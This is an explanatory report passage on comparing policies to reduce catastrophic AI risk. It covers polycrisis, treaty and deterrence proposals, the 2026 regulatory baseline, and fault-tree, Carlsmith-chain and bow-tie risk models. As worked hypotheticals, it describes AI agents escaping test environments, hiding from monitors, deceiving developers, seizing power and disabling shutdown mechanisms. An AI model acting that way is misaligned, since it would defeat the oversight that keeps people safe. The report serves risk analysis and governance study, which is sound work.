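But AI could also make relations between nuclear powers more stable. Better intelligence could show each government how far its rival had progressed, and AI inspectors might verify a treaty without revealing other secrets. AI could help negotiators find compromises they had missed, or help navies hide their submarines. Some of these uses could have the opposite effect, since surveillance that reassures a government about its rival's progress may also show it where to strike. The dangerous uses might come first. Governments would probably want long experience with an AI inspector before relying on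 it, but the mere suspicion that a rival could track their submarines might alarm them.

Not knowing whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely may itself be a reason to worry. Suppose the risk is 0.5 per cent a year, and AI is equally likely to cut it tenfold or raise it tenfold. The average of 0.05 and 5 per cent is about 2.5 per cent, five times the original risk. This result depends on assuming that a tenfold cut and a tenfold rise are equally likely. If AI were instead equally likely to raise or lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points, the average would stay at 0.5 per cent.

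A war could lead to lasting control by a small group if the winner had no rivals left, or if a wartime government kept its emergency powers. It could also lead to AI control. Armies might let AI make more decisions to keep up with the enemy's machines, then find they could not fight without it.

### Bales's polycrisis model

Bales describes a "polycrisis", in which several harms from AI interact and together cause a catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system pursues its goals without limit. His model therefore applies even if the usual assumptions behind a sudden AI takeover are wrong.

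In this model, AI causes several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and the spread of weapons. These harms interact, so together they do much more damage than they would separately, enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

Bales argues that one harm can weaken a society's ability to respond to other problems. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that makes a country harder to govern. Frequent emergencies can use up money and staff, as Covid-19 did in British hospitals. Wealthy people who can pay for private healthcare and security have less reason to fix public problems. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are.

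A weakened society would be less able to stop a few people from concentrating power or to halt a gradual handover of decisions to AI. A deliberate takeover by AI would also be easier because AI systems would already hold much of the power and people would be less able to organise against them. An assessor who thinks today's society could resist a takeover should also consider whether a society in crisis could.

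Bales claims only that this kind of catastrophe is plausible enough to study. He deliberately focuses on what could go wrong, but accepts that one harm can reduce another, for example when a dramatic AI accident leads to careful regulation. The claim that the damage would be permanent is the hardest to support. Germany went through military defeat, hyperinflation and mass unemployment between 1918 and 1933 and then became a dictatorship, which fits Bales's account of how crises can concentrate power, but the dictatorship did not last.

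If harms do interact in this way, scoring risks one at a time can miss catastrophes. Suppose an engineered epidemic would kill 600,000 people and a wave of attacks on hospital computers would kill 2,000. Even added together, these deaths fall short of the million that Saeri and colleagues used as their threshold for a catastrophe. But if both happened at once and hospitals could not treat the sick, 1.1 million people might die. Scoring each harm alone would also undervalue protection for hospital computers, which would save 2,000 lives in normal times but 500,000 during the epidemic.

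Experts could include such knock-on effects in their estimate for each risk, but might then count the same catastrophe twice. Asking about every combination is impractical, since the 24 risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey form 276 pairs and more than 16 million combinations of two or more. Bales's argument suggests a simpler approach, in which experts estimate how much each harm would weaken society's ability to respond, then how dangerous the other harms would be in that weakened state. He tentatively recommends protecting people's ability to reflect and cooperate when new problems arise. Scoring each harm alone could easily miss the value of this protection, because much of the benefit would come from making other harms less damaging.

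## Specifying the policies to be compared

The policies in the table need to be defined as precisely as the outcomes. A label such as "an international pause" is too vague for anyone to estimate the probability of each outcome under it. It could mean that five companies promise to wait six months, or that inspectors from rival governments monitor every large data centre for thirty years.

### Seven questions about any policy

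A policy package, meaning a set of rules, institutions and enforcement measures that experts assess together, has to answer seven questions:

1. Whom does it bind? A rule for American companies does not stop Chinese ones.
2. What does it limit? Governments could cap the computing power that goes into training, the abilities of finished models, certain uses of them, or research itself.
3. Who has access to the AI? A model that only one government can use creates different dangers from one that anybody can download.
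4. How do others check compliance? Inspectors may discover things that a company would leave out of its own report.
5. What happens to violators? A small fine may be worth paying to win a race.
6. When does it start, and what brings it to an end? A pause might last until a fixed date or until researchers have solved a problem.
7. How likely are governments to adopt it, and how likely are they to keep it?

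Each cell in the table assumes that the policy has come into force, so it should account for the chance that the policy later collapses, but not the chance that it is adopted. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent under business as usual, 5 per cent under a treaty that lasts, and 20 per cent under a treaty that breaks down and sets off a race. If the treaty has an even chance of lasting, its cell should show 12.5 per cent. The treaty would then be slightly better than a testing law that reduced the risk to 13 per cent.

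The chance of adoption still matters to anyone deciding which policy to campaign for. If a campaign could make the treaty one percentage point more likely, it would cut the risk by 0.025 percentage points. If the same effort could make the testing law ten points more likely, it would cut the risk by 0.2 points, eight times as much.

### Business as usual at the end of 2026

The comparison case already includes a good deal of law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever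 is higher.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents to the state and publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. Other states have struggled to pass or keep strong rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A Utah bill much like SB 53 died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

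Congress had still not passed a comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) noted. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Congress has not overridden them. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its original version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, one of its two sponsors published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress that month and take control in January, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and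 colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what they would do about AI.

American companies have also made promises that no court can enforce. In September six of them signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Companies can rewrite their own safety policies. In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Yet by November the company had delayed training its next model though no law required it to, so a written policy is an imperfect guide to what a company will do.

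The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks of advanced AI and to open a channel for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the two countries to share ways of testing models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). None of this limits what AI either country may build. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*,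 Global Times, 2026).

Because so much is changing, an assessor has to choose between freezing business as usual on a stated date and forecasting how it will develop. With a frozen baseline, the assessor treats the FRONTIER Act as a new policy and credits it with any risk it removes. An expert who assumes, without saying so, that Congress will pass the Act includes that benefit in the baseline and so finds that the Act changes nothing. Baselines also go out of date quickly. For example, Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts in late 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

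### Four directions governments could take

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four broad responses to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it soon.

In the "Light-Touch" scenario, private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention. In the "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold one another back by threatening to damage any project that gets too far ahead. In "Off Switch and Halt", governments first build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They later halt that work until researchers can show that it is safe to resume, which might take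 decades.

Barnett and Scher rated how much of each danger remains in each scenario:

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

This is a policy table with verbal ratings in place of probabilities. It makes some trade-offs easy to see. For example, a national project keeps dangerous models away from terrorists better than the Light-Touch approach, but makes war more likely. However, nobody can put the ratings into the formula for a policy's value, because "high" may mean 60 per cent for loss of control and 10 per cent for war.

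The ratings are also the judgement of two researchers who favour a halt. They list its difficulty among the drawbacks, but the low ratings seem to be for a halt that works. A halt that most countries joined and one secretly broke should have its own row. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would rate loss of control lower in the other three scenarios, and so would have much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt.

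Barnett and Scher doubt that the Light-Touch scenario can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI becomes important to their armies and economies. If they are right, a row for "light regulation until 2040" describes an unlikely scenario, and an assessor could replace it with one for what governments would do when they stepped in.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argued for deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because countries would expect this, none would try.

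Sabotage could start with spying. A rival might then secretly spoil a training run, attack the data centre's power supply or cooling with computer viruses, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think major powers already face this threat, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They want governments to make the threat more predictable by agreeing which actions would provoke which response and by building data centres far from cities. No government would need to trust another or sign a treaty.

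The main objection is that this kind of deterrence may be unstable. A nuclear power can wait until missiles have landed before it retaliates, but a saboteur has to act before the rival's AI is finished. As Barnett and Scher point out, deterrence therefore holds only while countries can see and interrupt one another's progress. Security at an AI company would have to be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but poor enough to let foreign spies in. Countries can probably see and interrupt rival projects while the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips. That could change if a government hid its project underground or a better method needed far fewer chips.

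A country could also attack by mistake. If an American company doubled its use of electricity, China would have to guess whether the company was serving more customers or training a superintelligence. The proposal explains what happens to violators in much more detail than what counts as a violation. An expert can't estimate how often such a regime would lead to war until somebody defines a violation, for instance as fully automating AI research.

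### Three packages on the seven points

Other proposals answer more of the questions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, wrote a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that estimated Amodei's waiting period, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States makes only good choices and other countries pursue their own interests. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose capping AI's abilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue for resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

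| | Draft agreement | Plan A | Resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it binds | A coalition led by the US and China, with the aim of including every country | The US and China, then other countries that follow the rules in return for benefits | Developers and users of AI, through each country's own laws |
| What it limits | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | AI above a capability ceiling, which the two countries raise together | Unsafe and harmful uses, with no cap on capability |
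| Who has access | The public keeps today's models | Everyone can use the new models, and most research is public | Everyone, including through downloadable models |
| How others check compliance | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, interviews with researchers | Chip tracking and mutual audits of data centres | Incident reports, disclosure rules, whistleblowers |
| What happens to violators | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | National penalties; if the deal fails, destruction of chips added under it | Ordinary penalties and lawsuits |
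| Start and end | No fixed start; ends when superintelligence can be built safely | Late 2020s to about 2040 | Can start now; no end date |
| Adoption and durability | Needs political will that does not yet exist | Needs both powers to agree, and to stay in for a decade or more | Governments can adopt it piece by piece |

### How the draft agreement would work

The draft agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would ban training another model on that scale. The FRONTIER Act would begin to apply only at a hundred times the agreement's limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high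 would be far worse than setting it too low.

To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which few factories can make. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and informants. Governments would then gather the chips in monitored data centres, where monitors would check whether they were running existing models, which the agreement permits, or training new ones.

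Chip controls alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power. The agreement therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Governments would check compliance with this ban partly by interviewing researchers. Checking could be harder than counting chips, since a few people can develop an idea without much equipment.

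An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring in nearly every other country through security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions. They think an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up.

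If sanctions failed, the coalition could disrupt a forbidden project, so the agreement also relies on the threat of sabotage. But the agreement would state in advance what counts as a violation and give countries a way to prove their innocence, both of which MAIM lacks. Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. They accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI and that useful technology would be delayed.

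### How Plan A would work

Plan A also depends on locating chips, but it allows AI to keep improving. Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote parts of the plan but is not a listed author, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips and move them to data centres that each side could audit. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take another one to two years to develop.

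In the story, new training stops for about six months in 2029. From the early 2030s the two countries let companies train stronger models up to a shared ceiling, which the countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at models about as capable as the greatest human experts. These models might still be misaligned, so they work inside sealed data centres, monitored by AI from other companies and countries. The models spend several years working on alignment and other problems. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over matters such as the launch of nuclear weapons. Elected or other human leaders still make ordinary policy.

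The plan is meant to finish within a decade or two because the deal is expected to weaken. Alexander points to the New START nuclear treaty, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026, and to the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years. A country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips could also use them to train a dangerous AI in secret, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Better chips and methods would eventually let a small laboratory do the same.

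Plan A also makes most AI research public, while keeping the models inside secure data centres. A company would then gain little by rushing to find a better training method, because its competitors would see it at once. But secret projects could copy the method too.

The AI Futures Project considers Chinese agreement plausible partly because China is behind and would gain from an agreement that kept the two countries level. The United States might refuse for the same reason. An expert estimating the chance of adoption has to judge whether American leaders would fear AI enough to give up their lead.

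The plan is also vague about how the two countries would make decisions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a generally sympathetic critique, objects that the deal has no decision procedures. Suppose American officials think the next step up in capability is safe and Chinese officials do not. If either side can veto an increase, the ceiling may stay where it is for years. If each side can go ahead alone after a failed vote, the deal could end at the first serious disagreement. These are different policies and should have different probabilities of catastrophe.

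Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give a government a reason to stay in the deal when its leaders or relative power change. He also disputes the claim that the deal needs no trust, since each side would have to rely on the other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. Plan A is designed to make cheating pointless if the deal breaks down. Each country could hold a switch that disables chips the other has added since the deal, or both could build new data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. This would reduce what a country gained by leaving, but only if the switches worked and the leaders believed they would.

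### How a resilience package would work

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the forecast behind both agreements. They expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did, because hospitals, factories and governments adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast. They think this leaves time to notice problems and respond to them, and that people can keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

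A resilience policy would have companies disclose more about their systems and report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and fund research into how AI causes harm in practice. It would also help defenders adopt AI, for instance by letting software companies use it to find and fix weaknesses before criminals exploit them. To counter biological weapons, it would put more effort into detecting outbreaks and screening orders for genetic material than into keeping models secret.

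Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition, downloadable models and several regulators instead of one. They fear that restricting AI to a few licensed companies would mean that one leak or bad decision could affect everybody. They acknowledge that some of the measures they favour would make superintelligence harder to control if it arrived. The choice between resilience and a halt therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI could become dangerous and whether society would survive the first serious failure.

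Much of this package is already in force. SB 53 requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, so an assessor has to say what resilience would add to business as usual, such as a national reporting law or $10 billion a year for disease detection and computer security. The package also needs a rule for when the policy would change. Its supporters could state, for example, that governments would restrict the most capable models if AI began to replicate itself across the internet despite efforts to remove it. Without such a rule, experts will make different assumptions about whether governments tighten the policy when danger appears.

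### Policies that stop working if governments wait

A policy can also become unworkable before anyone adopts it. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asked whether governments that came to see AI as unacceptably dangerous would still be able to restrain it with a system like the draft agreement, which would limit training and monitor chips. He identified 15 developments that could defeat such a system, and judged five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. For example, a government that refuses inspections could later allow them, but researchers can't unlearn a more efficient way to train AI.

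Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. With a threefold annual fall, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁴ operations after a little over four years, and with a sixtyfold fall, after less than 14 months. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering any limit on computing power and monitor ever smaller groups of chips, until perhaps a single home computer was enough to train such a model and the limit became unworkable.

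Releasing a dangerous model could end the option suddenly. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The largest downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Barnett therefore thinks governments must stop such models before they are trained, when governments need to watch only large data centres.

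Chips are also spreading to more places, sometimes illegally. Lau and colleagues reported that in November a scandal led to a push in Congress for tighter export controls. The scandal involved the chipmaker Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and governments might recognise it only after passing it. Barnett recommends preparing now for a restriction that may never be needed. Governments would track chips and put location devices in new ones, encourage customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries. They would also develop ways to monitor data centres, make companies report what their models can do, and begin sharing information with rivals. He thinks these preparations would cost relatively little. He accepts that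 they matter less for governments content with the weaker assurance provided by measures such as laws that hold companies liable for harm.

His argument means that a policy's start date can change its probabilities as much as its rules do, so a halt in 2027 and the same halt in 2030 need separate rows. But waiting may also make governments more willing to act, particularly after a serious accident. Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to a halt in 2027 that would remove 60 per cent of the risk, and a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to a halt in 2030 that would remove 20 per cent. The expected reduction in risk is 3 per cent for the 2027 halt and 4 per cent for the 2030 halt. If tracking chips from 2027 onwards allowed the 2030 halt to remove 50 per cent of the risk, its expected reduction would rise to 10 per cent.

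## Modelling the steps from policy to outcome

Nobody can observe how often a treaty or an audit law prevents loss of control, so the probabilities in a policy table have to come from judgement. Engineers who study rare accidents make such judgements easier by splitting the route to an accident into steps, estimating the probability of each and combining the estimates. A policy changes the probability of one or more steps. A reader who doubts the total can see which estimate to challenge.

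### Fault trees, event trees, bow-ties and Bayesian networks

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes. A company might use one to estimate how likely an AI agent is to escape from its test environment this year. An agent might try to leave and the network isolation might fail, or an employee might connect the test machines to the internet by mistake. The inputs are the probabilities of these basic events, and the output is the probability of an escape by either route. If an agent has a 60 per cent chance of trying and the isolation then has a 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of both is 6 per cent. If the employee's mistake has a 4 per cent chance and the two routes are independent, the output is 1 − 0.94 × 0.96, or about 9.8 per cent. A rule that halved the failure rate of the isolation would reduce the output to 6.9 per cent.

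An event tree works forwards from the escape to its possible results. Its inputs are the probabilities of the escape and of each branch after it. Suppose the company's monitors notice 75 per cent of escapes within an hour, and staff stop 60 per cent of the rest before any serious damage. The tree then gives a probability of 7.3 per cent for an escape noticed quickly, 1.5 per cent for one stopped late and 1.0 per cent for serious damage. A law requiring better monitoring would change the probabilities at the first branch. If monitors noticed 90 per cent of escapes within an hour, the chance of serious damage would fall to 0.4 per cent.

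A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at the accident, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. It also shows the barriers on each route, such as network isolation or monitoring. Analysts estimate how likely each cause is and how often each barrier fails when needed, then calculate the probability of the accident and of each consequence. In the diagram, a policy adds a barrier or makes an existing one more reliable.

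These calculations can go wrong when steps share a cause. A more capable agent may be better at both escaping and hiding from monitors, so the agents that escape would be harder to notice than the average agent. A Bayesian network can represent this shared cause. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities joined by arrows. For each quantity, the analyst supplies a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. In this example, the agent's capability would point to both escape and detection. The analyst can then calculate the probabilities for any quantity from what they know or assume about the others.

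A Bayesian network represents a policy as another variable, with arrows to the steps it affects. To estimate the policy's causal effect, the analyst sets this variable to "in force" and removes any arrows leading into it. The method needs many inputs, since a variable with five yes-or-no causes requires 32 probabilities.

### Carlsmith's chain of six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) presents the best-known model of AI catastrophe, a simple chain of six premises that lead to an AI takeover by 2070. The premises concern the planning, strategically aware systems described earlier, which would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

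| Premise | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
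| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he did not give new values for each one.

The inputs are his own judgements. For the first premise he drew on expert opinion and on research at Open Philanthropy, the funder where he worked. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent with his mood and what was on his mind. He also warned that his friends and colleagues were mostly people already worried about AI, which could bias him in ways that are hard to correct.

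Carlsmith invited readers to substitute their own numbers. Someone in late 2026 who is almost certain that such systems will be feasible by 2070 could set the probability of the first premise to 100 per cent, which would raise Carlsmith's original overall estimate from 5 per cent to about 8 per cent.

His report does not assess policies, but an assessor can add them. Alignment research might lower the probability of the third premise, rules on deployment that of the fourth, and better emergency planning that of the fifth. If the rules cut the fourth from 65 to 45 per cent and left the others unchanged, the overall probability would fall from 5.1 to 3.6 per cent. But a country that enforced such rules might also respond better once damage began, which would lower the fifth too.

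### Mandatory audits and a shared cause

A shorter chain, with invented numbers, shows how much the links between steps can matter. Suppose AI systems take lasting control only if developers build a sufficiently powerful system, it is misaligned, nobody catches the problem in time, and people cannot recover control afterwards. Under current policy, an assessor gives these steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so the risk is 9 per cent. Mandatory audits would make developers more careful and catch more of their mistakes, lowering the second and third probabilities to 0.3 each and the risk to about 4 per cent.

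Now suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that its difficulty affects each of the last three steps. If alignment is hard, misalignment is more common, harder to detect and harder to correct.

| Policy and case | Built | Misaligned | Not caught | Not recovered | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current policy, alignment hard | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 40.3% |
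| Current policy, alignment easy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Audits, alignment hard | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 18.0% |
| Audits, alignment easy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |

The average probability for each step is the same as before. For example, the chance of misalignment under current policy is still 0.4, halfway between 0.7 and 0.1. But the total risk, averaged over the two cases, is about 20 per cent under current policy and 9 per cent with audits, more than twice the earlier figures.

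Counting outcomes across 1,000 possible futures under current policy shows why. Developers build the system in 900 of them, and alignment is hard in half of those. The system is misaligned in 315 of the futures where alignment is hard but only 45 of those where it is easy. Alignment is therefore hard in seven in eight of the futures with a misaligned system, so the chance of missing the misalignment is about 73 per cent rather than 50. Alignment is hard in nearly all the futures where it is missed, and the chance of failing to recover across those futures is about 78 per cent. Multiplying 0.9, 0.4, 0.725 and 0.78 gives the correct 20 per cent.

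Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is therefore sound if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The assessor who arrived at 9 per cent used the average chance of missing a problem, but should have used the chance of missing it if the system was already misaligned.

The error also affects the case for audits. Audits remove a little over half the risk in both versions, but that is 5 percentage points in the simple chain and 11 when alignment is a shared cause. Someone who thought the drawbacks of audits were as bad as an extra 8 points of risk would support them only on the second estimate. About 99 per cent of the risk under current policy comes from scenarios where alignment is hard. A safeguard that works only when alignment is easy would therefore remove almost none of the risk, however well it performed in tests on easily aligned systems.

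Shared causes can also lower the risk. Severe misalignment might be easier to notice because the system misbehaves openly. If misaligned systems went unnoticed only 20 per cent of the time in the hard case and 80 per cent in the easy one, the average chance of missing a problem would still be 50 per cent. But the chance that a system was both misaligned and unnoticed would be 11 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if the two steps were independent. An assessor therefore has to work out how the steps are related before adjusting a chain's estimate up or down.

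### Whether long chains understate the risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, calls the misuse of long chains of premises the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses it as a possible objection to his own method. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so may treat the later ones as more independent than they are, as in the simple version of the audit example.

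Using more steps can also bias the total downwards, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. An assessor who gives ten steps 90 per cent each gets 35 per cent. If the right figure for each was 98 per cent, the total should have been 82 per cent. A catastrophe can also happen even if a premise is false. Carlsmith mentions that somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore treats his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for cases that do not fit the premises.

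The opposite mistake is to use too few steps. For AI to take over by 2070, somebody must build the AI, the AI must seek power and people must fail to stop it. Someone who estimates the probability of takeover directly may forget one of these conditions and give too high a number. As Carlsmith points out, the possible biases of a long chain do not show that another method is better, and some events do require many things to go wrong.

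He tried to check for both problems by restating the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Their product was again about 5 per cent. He also restated the argument in terms of what would have to go right. But he doubted that these checks removed much bias, because he was already used to thinking about the original six premises. A stronger test would have different people estimate the long chain, the short chain and the outcome itself without seeing one another's answers. If their totals differed, they could look for the step responsible.

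Whether a model lists the steps to disaster or the steps to survival can have a similar effect. If disaster requires six failures, one success seems enough for survival. But if survival requires alignment to work, rivals to cooperate and governments to act in time, one failure seems enough for disaster. Both descriptions can be partly right. For example, good monitoring might prevent a takeover by one company's AI, but people would still have to prevent every later takeover.

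### Networks without a headline number

A network can show several routes to catastrophe and the causes they share. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the main disagreements about advanced AI as a network. The model builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, a literature review, and discussions with experts.

The map begins with questions such as how quickly hardware will improve and how intensely developers will compete. The answers affect when AI becomes highly capable and how fast it improves afterwards. Other parts cover whether AI systems learn unintended goals and whether safety research succeeds. The map ends with versions of the sudden and gradual pathways described earlier. In the sudden version, the coalition that gains a decisive advantage over everyone else may include people as well as AI systems.

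An assessor could add policies at several points in the map. An agreement to slow down would weaken competition, public funding could make safety research more likely to succeed, and stronger institutions could stop one project from gaining a decisive advantage. But an arrow in the map means only that knowing about one thing should change the estimate of another. For example, the map uses human evolution, which no policy can change, as evidence about how AI might develop. So an assessor would have to check which arrows represent causes before using the map to compare policies.

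The project supplied a structure and software that could hold probabilities, but it has no headline estimate comparable to Carlsmith's. The probabilities were supposed to come from experts, but according to *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the team had tested its methods internally and not yet with outside experts. It first wanted to find out whether experts meant the same things by the same terms. Asking when advanced AI will arrive is of little use if one expert is thinking of an office assistant and another of a system that could run a country. In one exercise, participants sorted cards with AI safety terms into groups and explained their choices.

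The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as whether the model's structure was wrong or long-term forecasting was unreliable. These would reduce confidence in the model's conclusions but not necessarily the estimated risk, since a faulty model can omit dangers as well as exaggerate them.

Building such networks by hand takes a lot of work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that extracts probabilistic models from written arguments. According to the thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Carlsmith's report is a convenient test case because it states each premise separately, gives it a probability and explains how it depends on the others. Most policy documents are much less explicit. In the thesis's *Conclusion*, Meyer acknowledges that the system handles unstated assumptions poorly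 and that standard Bayesian networks do not represent complex correlations well. Automation could make comparing arguments quicker, but a person would still have to check whether the extracted network included the important shared causes.

### A bow-tie model of the risk to 2070

A preprint posted in June 2026 uses a bow-tie diagram to estimate the chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side of the diagram shows six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The table gives the preprint's central values. The last column is each threat's probability multiplied by the failure rates of all its barriers.

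| Threat | Chance it arises | Barriers and how often they fail | Chance it leads to loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | Containment 60%, computing limits 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| AI seeks power and resources | 18% | Tests and audits 50%, international rules 55%, computing limits 40% | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its developers | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
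| AI's values become impossible to change | 12% | Oversight 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| AI disables shutdown mechanisms | 14% | Hardware failsafes 65%, backup switches 60%, computing limits 40% | 2.2% |
| People use aligned AI as a weapon | 10% | Access controls 45%, international rules 55% | 2.5% |

Adding the six routes gives about 12.4 per cent. The preprint also allows for uncertainty by giving each input a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. The failure rate for containment, for instance, ranges from 50 to 70 per cent. A Monte Carlo simulation drew random values from these ranges 1,000 times and recalculated the total each time. The median was 12.8 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results fell between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent.

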